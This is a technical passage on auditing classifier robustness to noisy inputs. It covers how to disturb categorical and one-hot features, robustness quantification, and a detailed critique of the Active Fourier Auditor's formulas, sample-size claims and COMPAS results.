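| Share of values disturbed | Breast cancer: σ for double the error | Times √share | MNIST: σ for double the error | Times √share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.605 | 0.303 | 0.465 | 0.232 |
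| 50% | 0.433 | 0.306 | 0.282 | 0.199 |
| 75% | 0.351 | 0.304 | 0.203 | 0.176 |
| 100% | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.153 | 0.153 |

The breast-cancer network follows this rule almost exactly, as a linear classifier with many small weights would. The MNIST network is more robust to strong noise on a few pixels than to noise with the same total variance spread over all of them.

### The columns that received no noise

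Levene and Harris list 19 of the 28 heart-disease inputs as categorical, so at most nine received noise. All 30 breast-cancer inputs are continuous and received noise. The heart-disease curve may therefore be flat only because the network could rely on the 19 inputs that never changed. The curve does not show how the network reacts to errors in those inputs.

They leave categories alone because changing one makes a different case. In their example, a record with the gender changed describes another person, for whom a different prediction may be correct. Prakash R and colleagues, whom they cite, add that categories often divide a population into groups that differ in many other ways. Changing the season in a weather record from summer to winter, for instance, would also require a large change in temperature. But Prakash R and colleagues make an exception for models in which most inputs are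 categorical, and the heart-disease network is such a model.

However, a changed entry can also represent a recording error rather than a different patient. If a clerk ticks the wrong box for gender, the correct diagnosis stays the same, and a robust classifier should ideally still find it. A patient whose blood pressure really is 5 mmHg higher is also a different case, but people generally accept adding noise to blood pressure because the readings are inexact. The decision to disturb a column should depend on how often its entries are wrong, and a doctor's judgement of chest pain is probably wrong more often than a patient's recorded age.

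An auditor who changes categories at random to test for recording errors should match the amount of noise in each column to that column's error rate. It would be wrong to use the same test to decide how a classifier should treat men and women.

### Flipping a category stored as bits

Neural networks take numbers as inputs, so programmers usually one-hot encode categories, giving each level its own column, with a 1 in the column for the actual level and 0s in the rest. The usual version of the heart-disease data has only 13 attributes, so many of the 28 inputs are probably one-hot columns.

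One of those attributes, the type of chest pain, has four levels. In one-hot form it takes up four bits, such as 0100. Independent flips with p = 0.05 have these results:

| Result | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0100 | 81.5% |
| More than one level | 0110 | 13.6% |
| No level | 0000 | 4.3% |
| One different level | 0010 | 0.7% |

About 18% of draws are invalid because they give a patient more than one type of chest pain or none of the four. Only 0.7% produce a different valid level, which takes one flip to clear the current level and another to set the new one. Fewer than 4% of the draws that change anything are therefore valid. In a table with eight such categorical variables, 79% of noisy records would contain at least one impossible entry.

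The prediction-change rate then mostly measures how the classifier handles records that cannot exist. When two levels of a category are both set to 1, a linear classifier adds the weights of both, while a decision tree follows whichever bit it checks first. Neither response is much use for predicting how the classifier handles real errors. Separate probabilities for adding and deleting 1s, as for sparse data, don't solve this, because independent flips cannot guarantee that exactly one 1 remains.

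If the four levels are stored as a two-bit code, every flip produces a valid level, but the result depends on the arbitrary choice of code. When each bit flips with probability 5%, moving from 00 to 01 takes one flip and has probability 4.75%, while moving from 00 to 11 takes two and has probability 0.25%. Bit flips are fine for a yes/no column that occupies a single bit.

### Switching levels or resampling them

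It is better to treat a categorical column as one feature and replace its level. One method switches an entry to a different level with a fixed probability, choosing each of the other levels equally often. For a yes/no column, this is the same as bit-flip noise. Another method, resampling, replaces the entry with a random draw from the column's observed frequencies. The draw sometimes returns the original level, so resampling needs a higher probability to change the same number of entries.

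Suppose the four levels make up 50%, 30%, 19% and 1% of a column. Switching 5% of entries and resampling 8% both change about 5% of entries, but they affect the levels differently.

| Level's share of the column | Chance of change, switching | Chance of change, resampling | Share after switching | Share after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 48.3% | 50% |
| 30% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 29.7% | 30% |
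| 19% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 19.4% | 19% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 1% |

Switching is equally likely to change any patient's level, but it makes the rarest level 2.6 times as common. Resampling keeps the column's frequencies but changes the level of patients with the rarest level twice as often as that of patients with the most common one. If predictions for patients with the rarest level then change more often, the extra noise may be the cause rather than the classifier. Switching is therefore better for comparing groups of patients, and resampling is better for measuring the average rate of prediction changes on realistic-looking data. If the auditor knows which levels people tend to confuse, using a table of those error rates is better than either method.

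Prakash R and colleagues test an extreme form of resampling, which they call shuffling, in which every entry is a fresh draw. They object that it treats a change from foggy to rainy weather like a change from foggy to sunny, and that it can create combinations of categories that make no sense. Their alternative picks only combinations that occur in the training data and are close to the original. Two categories are close if their average outcomes are similar. Among the credit card customers, the default rate was 25.6% for those whose education ended at high school, 23.5% for university, 19.7% for graduate school and 7.7% for "others". On a scale where the two most different categories are 1 apart, university is 0.12 from high school, 0.21 from graduate school and 0.88 from "others".

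Ruling out impossible combinations is sensible, but this way of measuring closeness suits recording errors poorly, because someone who enters the wrong level of education doesn't choose it for its similar default rate. The method also favours changes that barely affect the average outcome, so a model that has learned those averages will tend to look stable. Prakash R and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge of the levels may give a better measure.

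Their experiment shows that leaving the categorical columns undisturbed can change how models rank for stability. They compared a generalized linear model, boosted decision trees and a neural network, and measured how far noise moved each model's output. With noise of 5% of a standard deviation on the numeric columns only, the linear model was the most stable, at 0.42, followed by the neural network at 0.50 and the trees at 0.52. When they disturbed only sex, education and marital status, the trees were the most stable and the neural network the least. With noise on all columns, the neural network came last because it relied more heavily on the three categorical columns. The combined result depends on how much noise each kind of column gets, so reporting the numeric and categorical results separately is more useful.

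### Disturbing the probabilities instead of the record

Robustness quantification avoids invalid records by changing the classifier's probabilities instead of the record. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, apply it to classifiers that learn a joint probability for every combination of class and features. They ask how wrong those probabilities could be before the prediction for a given record changed.

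To disturb the learned distribution P, they mix it with any other distribution Q:

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

The robustness of a prediction is the smallest ε at which some choice of Q stops the predicted class from being the only most probable one. Suppose a patient's exact combination of features has probability 0.03 together with "disease" and 0.01 together with "no disease". The most damaging Q puts all its probability on this combination with "no disease". The two classes are then tied when

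(1 − ε) × 0.03 = (1 − ε) × 0.01 + ε,

which gives ε = 0.02/1.02, or about 2%. In general, ε = g/(1 + g), where g is the gap between the joint probabilities of the top two classes.

In a table with many columns, every exact combination is rare, so g is tiny for all records. With continuous columns, this ε is typically zero. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, solve this with a different measure of distance between distributions. If the classifier gives its top two classes probabilities p₁ and p₂ for a record, the robustness becomes

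(p₁ − p₂)/p₁.

For the same patient, these probabilities are 75% and 25%, so the result is 0.67. The formula works for any classifier that outputs probabilities and for any mixture of columns.

With only two classes, however, p₂ is 1 − p₁, so this measure ranks predictions in the same order as the classifier's own confidence. It also cannot detect a nearby boundary. Suppose a network gives "disease" a probability of 99% on one side of a sharp boundary and 1% on the other. A record beside the boundary scores 0.99, although Gaussian noise could change its prediction almost half the time. A record with probabilities of 55% and 45% scores only 0.18, even if no realistic error in the data would change its prediction.

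The method is also meant to identify predictions that are likely to be wrong because the classifier learned from too little data or from a different population. In tests on artificial data, Detavernier and De Bock trained naïve Bayes classifiers on 25 to 100 examples, sometimes from a shifted distribution. Robustness separated right predictions from wrong ones better than five measures of uncertainty did when training data were scarce or shifted, and was competitive with them otherwise.

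The advantage is less clear on real data. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) compared three robustness measures with six measures of uncertainty on 11 datasets. For naïve Bayes, keeping only the quarter of predictions that each measure rated most trustworthy gave an average accuracy of 91.6% with the best robustness measure and 91.3% with the best uncertainty measure. For generative forests, a probabilistic version of random forests, keeping only the top tenth gave 90.5% with the best robustness measure and 91.7% with the best uncertainty measure. That uncertainty measure requires retraining the classifier on several resampled copies of the data, while the robustness measures need only the original classifier.

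## An audit that estimates robustness from Fourier coefficients

An outside auditor often has only black-box access to a classifier, able to send it inputs and read the labels it returns. The obvious way to estimate the prediction-change rate is to send pairs of original and noisy inputs and count how often the two labels differ. Ajarra and colleagues propose the Active Fourier Auditor (AFA), which instead estimates the classifier's largest Fourier coefficients and uses them in a formula for the rate, without adding noise to any inputs.

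The Fourier coefficients don't depend on the noise, so one list gives the rate at every flip probability, while plain sampling needs new noisy copies for each. The same list also gives two measures of fairness. But the published method has mistakes in its definitions, formula and theory, and some of its experimental results are hard to explain.

### One symbol for two kinds of noise

Ajarra and colleagues use ρ for the amount of noise in both noise models. For Gaussian noise, they add a normal variable with variance ρ² to each feature, so ρ is the noise scale σ. In their formula for bit flips, each feature keeps its value with probability (1 + ρ)/2, so ρ is the bit correlation. A larger ρ therefore means more Gaussian noise but fewer flips.

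The table uses the three values of ρ from their experiments. The rates are for a linear classifier with many small weights and b = 0. The inputs are standard normal for Gaussian noise and uniformly random bits for bit flips.

| ρ | Average rate if ρ is the noise scale | Flip probability if ρ is the bit correlation | Average rate under those flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.8% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
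| 0.30 | 9.3% | 35.0% | 40.3% |
| 0.35 | 10.7% | 32.5% | 38.6% |

Another problem appears where Ajarra and colleagues first present the two noise models side by side. They describe bit flips as multiplying each feature by a Bernoulli variable, which is 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise. Read literally, this never flips a feature. Multiplying −1 or +1 by 0 gives 0, a value that no feature has in a real input. If the features were 0s and 1s, the same rule could turn 1s into 0s but never 0s into 1s, like the sparsity-aware noise for word lists with p₊ = 0.

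The definition is probably missing a step. If a fair coin toss replaces each erased bit, the result is O'Donnell's election with garbled votes, and ρ is the bit correlation, as in the later formula. But a reader could instead guess that the variable should take the values +1 and −1, so that each feature flips with probability 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.9, that probability would be 10% instead of 5%.

A similar slip affects individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar predictions. Ajarra and colleagues measure it with the same kind of noise, restricted to l of the features, but they define (1 + ρ)/2 as the probability that a feature flips. To fit the formulas, it should be the probability that the feature stays the same. *Active Fourier Verifier* (Ajarra, 2023), a set of slides on an earlier version of the method, defines it that way for both properties.

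### The published formula

For bit flips, Ajarra and colleagues give the prediction-change rate as

Σ ρ^|S| ĥ(S)².

This sum is the noise stability, and the rate is (1 − stability)/2. The mistake comes from a step in the proof, which is in an appendix of the extended version, *Active Fourier Auditor* (2024). That step equates the probability that h(x) and h(y) differ with the mean of h(x)h(y), but for labels of −1 and +1, the mean falls as that probability rises.

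Coding the labels as 0 and 1, as Ajarra and colleagues do in another part of the paper, doesn't help, because the mean of the product is then the probability that both predictions are 1.

| Classifier, with p = 0.05 | Published formula | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| One bit copied | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Majority of 3 bits | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Parity of 20 bits | 0.12 | 0.44 |

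The two columns would match only for a classifier with a rate of exactly ⅓. An auditor who applied the published formula as written would rank these four classifiers in the wrong order and conclude that noise always changes the output of a constant classifier.

The same formula appears in the 2023 slides and in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2025. As of February 2026, Ajarra and colleagues had not revised the version they posted online in October 2024. The auditor can correct AFA's result by subtracting it from 1 and halving the difference, which also halves any estimation error.

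### Searching for the large coefficients

A classifier with n binary features has 2ⁿ Fourier coefficients, so AFA looks only for those whose size is at least some threshold τ. It uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, from a 1989 paper on cryptography. The algorithm sorts the subsets of features into buckets according to which of the first k features they include. The weight of a bucket is the sum of the squared coefficients of its subsets.

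1. Start with one bucket that contains every subset. Its weight is 1.
2. Split each bucket in two, according to whether the subsets include the next feature.
3. Estimate the weight of each new bucket, and discard those with little weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every remaining bucket contains a single subset.

In Ajarra's slides, the search estimates each bucket's weight to within τ²/4 and discards the bucket if the estimate is at most τ²/2. A bucket containing a coefficient of size τ weighs at least τ², so it always survives. Every survivor's true weight is more than τ²/4, and since the weights add up to at most 1, fewer than 4/τ² buckets survive each round. For τ = 0.1, the limit is 400 buckets, however many features there are.

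Suppose the classifier is the majority of the first three of 20 bits. It has four nonzero coefficients, each ½ or −½, so each has a weight of ¼. The first round produces two buckets with weight ½, and the second produces four with weight ¼. Each later round splits the four buckets with nonzero weight into eight, four of which have no weight. With accurate estimates, the search examines 150 buckets to find all four nonzero coefficients among more than a million.

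#### Weighing a bucket

The search can estimate the weight of a bucket without knowing any of the coefficients in it. Let S be the set of features that the bucket's subsets include from among the first k. The auditor draws random values for all the features after the k-th, then completes them with two independent random settings of the first k features, to get two inputs x and x′. The auditor queries both and calculates

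h(x) x^S h(x′) x′^S.

The mean of this product over many such pairs is the bucket's weight. With the later features fixed, averaging h(x)x^S over the first k features removes every Fourier term outside the bucket. Multiplying two independent copies gives the square of what remains, and averaging this square over the later features gives the sum of the bucket's squared coefficients.

This search only works if the auditor can choose the inputs, because two rows of real data will rarely agree on every feature after the k-th. Ajarra and colleagues describe their queries as draws from the data distribution in one place and as adaptive in another, but the search needs adaptive queries. It also sends the classifier many inputs that would never occur in practice, because it combines the beginning of one random input with the end of another.

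#### The coefficients left out

AFA estimates the stability by adding up ρ^|S| ĥ(S)² over the subsets that it found. The missing terms are never negative when ρ is positive, so leaving them out makes the stability too low and the corrected rate too high. An auditor can limit this error. If the squared coefficients on the list add up to W, and the list gives a stability of s, then the true rate lies between

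(W − s)/2 and (1 − s)/2,

apart from sampling error. For the majority of three bits, W is 1 and the two limits coincide. For the majority of 101 bits, no coefficient is larger than 0.08. A search with τ = 0.2 finds none of them, so W and s are both 0 and the limits are 0% and 50%. AFA's corrected estimate would be the upper limit, 50%, although the actual rate at p = 0.05 is 14.0%.

When W is close to 1, the list is nearly a copy of the classifier, because the sign of the sum of its terms gives the right label on all but at most a fraction 1 − W of inputs. On uniformly random bits, a list good enough to guarantee an accurate rate is therefore usually good enough to reconstruct most of the classifier's behaviour, although Ajarra and colleagues present AFA as a way to audit a classifier without reconstructing it. Owners may object to this. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness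 with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) warn that existing audits, particularly those in which the auditor chooses the inputs, can expose a model to copying, and they propose a fairness audit designed to reveal less about the model.

### Two bits that always agree

The Fourier formula assumes uniformly random bits, but real features are usually correlated, so Ajarra and colleagues replace the parities with functions adapted to the data distribution. Their slides describe building these functions with the Gram–Schmidt process, which takes the parities in order and subtracts from each the part that earlier functions already account for on real data. It then rescales the remainder to have a mean square of 1, or sets the function to zero if nothing remains.

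Suppose that two bits always agree in the data and are equally likely to be both −1 or both +1. The process then gives these functions:

| Parity | Its value on real data | Function after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | x₁ | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 0 |

Suppose one classifier always returns 1 and another returns the product x₁x₂. On real data the product is always 1, so both have a coefficient of 1 for the empty set and 0 for every other set.

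Noise never changes the constant classifier's output, but it changes the product whenever exactly one of the two bits flips. At p = 0.05, this has probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. The two classifiers have the same list of coefficients but prediction-change rates of 0% and 9.5%, so neither a corrected formula nor a larger sample can solve the problem.

This is because flipping one bit produces an input on which the bits disagree. Such inputs never occur in the data, so the coefficients contain no information about how the classifier labels them. Ajarra's slides mention another way to handle correlated data, expanding h divided by the probability of each input, but it doesn't help here because that quotient is undefined at inputs that cannot occur.

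The formula also fails when the correlation is strong but not perfect. If the two bits agree 99% of the time, the coefficients can tell the two classifiers apart. The product then has a squared coefficient of 0.9604 for the empty set and 0.0396 for the function built from x₁x₂. At ρ = 0.9, the formula gives a stability of

0.9604 + 0.81 × 0.0396 = 0.9925,

and so a rate of 0.4%, even after the correction. The actual rate is still 9.5%. The original derivation relied on each parity keeping a correlation of ρ^|S| with its noisy copy and having none with the noisy copies of other parities. The adapted functions generally lack this property under independent flips.

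Ajarra and colleagues recognise a version of this problem when they discuss group fairness. They reject a measure that flips a person's group membership because the altered record may not belong to the data distribution. But their robustness measure alters records in the same way.

An auditor who can choose inputs could keep the ordinary parities, find the large coefficients over uniformly random bits, and use them to calculate the local rate at each row of real data. The product x₁x₂ has only one nonzero coefficient, which is 1. Its mean prediction on noisy copies of a row is 0.81x₁x₂, so the local rate is (1 − 0.81)/2 = 9.5% at every row, which is correct. The small coefficients that the search leaves out could still matter, because the limits above apply to the average over uniform inputs, not over real ones.

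#### Continuous features

Ajarra and colleagues also use the adapted functions for continuous features. The rest of the calculation doesn't carry over to Gaussian noise, although they state that it follows naturally. At ρ = 0 there is no Gaussian noise, so every classifier has a rate of zero, but the corrected bit-flip formula gives 50% for any balanced classifier.

Their example of the adapted functions has a smaller mistake. It uses two independent standard normal features and a third equal to their product, and treats four of the eight parities as redundant. This would be right for random ±1 bits, but for normal features x₁x₃ equals x₁²x₂, which differs from x₂ because x₁² is not always 1.

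### How far plain sampling gets

The alternative to all this is plain sampling, with a new input from the data for each draw. After m independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, guarantees that

P(error of at least ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

Therefore, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) draws are enough to keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound holds for any rate, but when the rate is low, the estimate varies less and fewer draws are enough. The table uses 95% confidence, and its last column uses the normal approximation.

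| Accuracy wanted | Draws, any rate (Hoeffding) | Draws, if the rate is about 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 4,612 | 457 |
| 1 percentage point | 18,445 | 1,825 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1.8 million | 182,000 |

Each draw takes two queries. An auditor can use fewer queries by making several noisy copies of each input, but draws that share an input aren't independent, so the bound doesn't apply to the average rate.

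These figures don't depend on the number of features, whether the features are correlated, what kind of noise the auditor adds or how many labels the classifier has. In the example of the two bits that always agree, 1,000 draws would change the product's label about 95 times and would never change the constant classifier's label.

If no label changes in m draws, the rate may still be above zero. A classifier with rate r produces no changes with probability (1 − r)ᵐ, which is more than 5% unless r is above about 3/m. Zero changes in 1,000 draws are therefore compatible with a rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 changed predictions in a million. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, an auditor would need about 3 million draws with no changes, or rare-event sampling if the classifier provides scores.

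### The claim of fewer queries

For plain sampling, halving the error takes four times as many draws. Ajarra and colleagues claim that AFA needs only twice as many, because its sample size grows like

(1/ε) √ln(1/δ)

instead of (1/ε²) ln(1/δ). For an error of 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, this would mean a few hundred samples, apart from constant factors, instead of thousands. In the 2023 slides, Ajarra's bound for the same task still grew like 1/ε².

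The improvement comes from using pairs of samples. A squared coefficient is the mean of h(x)ψ(x)h(x′)ψ(x′) over two independent inputs x and x′, where ψ is the parity or adapted function for that subset. m samples give m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and the proof in *Active Fourier Auditor* treats all of them as independent. With about m² independent values, the error would shrink like 1/m.

But the pairs are not independent, because each of the m samples belongs to m − 1 pairs. For example, a classifier that returns +1 for 80% of inputs has a mean output of 0.6, so its squared coefficient for the empty set is 0.36. If the 499,500 pairs from 1,000 samples were independent, the typical error in estimating 0.36 would be 0.0013. The actual typical error is 0.030, about 23 times as large, because a slight excess of positive labels among the samples shifts nearly all the pairs in the same direction.

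The claim cannot be proved for classifiers in general. Imagine a classifier with a very large number of features, where each input's label was chosen at random with an 80% chance of +1. As long as noise hardly ever leaves an input unchanged, it changes the label at a rate of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. With a 79% chance of +1, the rate would be 33.2%. To tell these two cases apart, an auditor has to distinguish an 80% coin from a 79% coin, and each query of a new input is one more toss, no matter how cleverly the auditor chooses it. The number of queries needed therefore grows like 1/ε². A quantum computer could get around this limit, as in the proposal by Wollschläger and colleagues for speeding up certificates.

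The bound in the published theorem has another fault. It multiplies 1/ε by

C(1 − 4C′),

where C is the sum of ρ^|S| over the subsets on AFA's list and C′ is the same sum over the subsets left out. The two sums together equal (1 + ρ)ⁿ. With 10 features, ρ = 0.3, and a list made up of the empty set and the ten single features, C is 4 and C′ is 9.8. The required number of samples is then negative.

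The search also needs many queries. With τ = 0.1, it has to estimate each bucket's weight to within 0.0025. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1.2 million pairs of queries are enough to do this for one bucket with 95% confidence. If an auditor has only 1,000 queries and uses them all on one bucket, the same inequality guarantees an estimate only to within 0.12, which is accurate enough only for τ of about 0.7 or more. A smaller sample may work in practice, but the search's guarantee doesn't cover it.

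### The COMPAS results

Ajarra and colleagues compared AFA with plain sampling on COMPAS, a dataset on US criminal defendants that researchers often use to study fairness. They used a logistic regression as the classifier and gave each method 1,000 samples. They calculated the true values from the whole dataset and averaged the estimation errors over 10 runs.

| Average error in estimating | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.30 | ρ = 0.35 |
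|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, by plain sampling | 0.033 | 0.333 | 0.299 |
| Robustness, by AFA | 0.016 | 0.078 | 0.139 |
| Individual fairness, by plain sampling | 0.036 | 0.309 | 0.248 |
| Individual fairness, by AFA | 0.029 | 0.047 | 0.092 |

AFA has the smaller error for both properties at every value of ρ. Ajarra and colleagues attribute this to AFA's lower sample requirement and add that its advantage grows with ρ, but for robustness the advantage grows from 0.017 to 0.255 and then shrinks to 0.160.

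Their explanation cannot account for the errors of about 0.3. The standard error of a rate estimated from 1,000 independent draws is at most 0.016, or 0.022 if the 1,000 samples are single queries that form only 500 pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that plain sampling misses by 0.333 in one run of 500 pairs is less than 1 in 10⁴⁷. Average errors this large over 10 runs mean that either the plain estimator and the "true" value measured different quantities or something went wrong in the experiment.

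Confusion between rate and stability, the most obvious explanation, doesn't account for the 0.300 rise in plain sampling's error between ρ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.30. Over that interval, ρᵏ rises by at most 0.05 for any k, and the squared coefficients add up to at most 1, so the stability given by the formula rises by at most 0.05. The corresponding rate falls by at most 0.025, so the gap between the two can change by at most 0.075. If the experiment used Gaussian noise instead, the rate of a logistic regression could have changed by at most 0.044, which is also too little to explain the rise.

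A difference in inputs could also be the cause. Ajarra and colleagues describe plain sampling as drawing from the space of input features, while the true values come from rows of the dataset. If that means uniformly random inputs, the two could differ a lot, but the difference should also have shown up at ρ = 0.25, where the error was only 0.033. A misplaced digit is unlikely too, because the error for individual fairness jumps similarly.

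A programming error seems more likely. For example, if the code added no noise at the two higher settings, plain sampling would return a rate of zero, and its error would equal the true rate. A true rate of about 0.3 is plausible when noise flips a third of the features, and it would fall slightly as ρ rises, as the reported errors do. This is only a guess, because the appendix gives no cause. Finding the cause would require checking the code that produced the table.

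AFA's errors are easier to explain, because they grow by about 0.06 from each value of ρ to the next, and confusing rate with stability could produce growth of up to 0.075. Whatever the cause, a correctly working plain sampler would have roughly matched AFA at ρ = 0.25 and clearly beaten it at the other two values, since its average error is at most about 0.013 with 1,000 draws, or 0.018 with 500 pairs.

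The group-fairness results in the same paper look better for AFA, but they also need checking. AFA estimated the difference between two groups in the share of positive predictions, and its error was smaller than plain sampling's for all nine combinations of three datasets and three types of model. However, three combinations have the same errors, 0.077 for plain sampling and 0.006 for AFA: logistic regression on COMPAS, a random forest on COMPAS, and a random forest on a dataset of student grades. The neural networks on COMPAS and on the student data also have the same errors as each other, 0.225 for plain sampling and 0.147 for AFA. Identical results to three decimal places on different datasets suggest a copying error.
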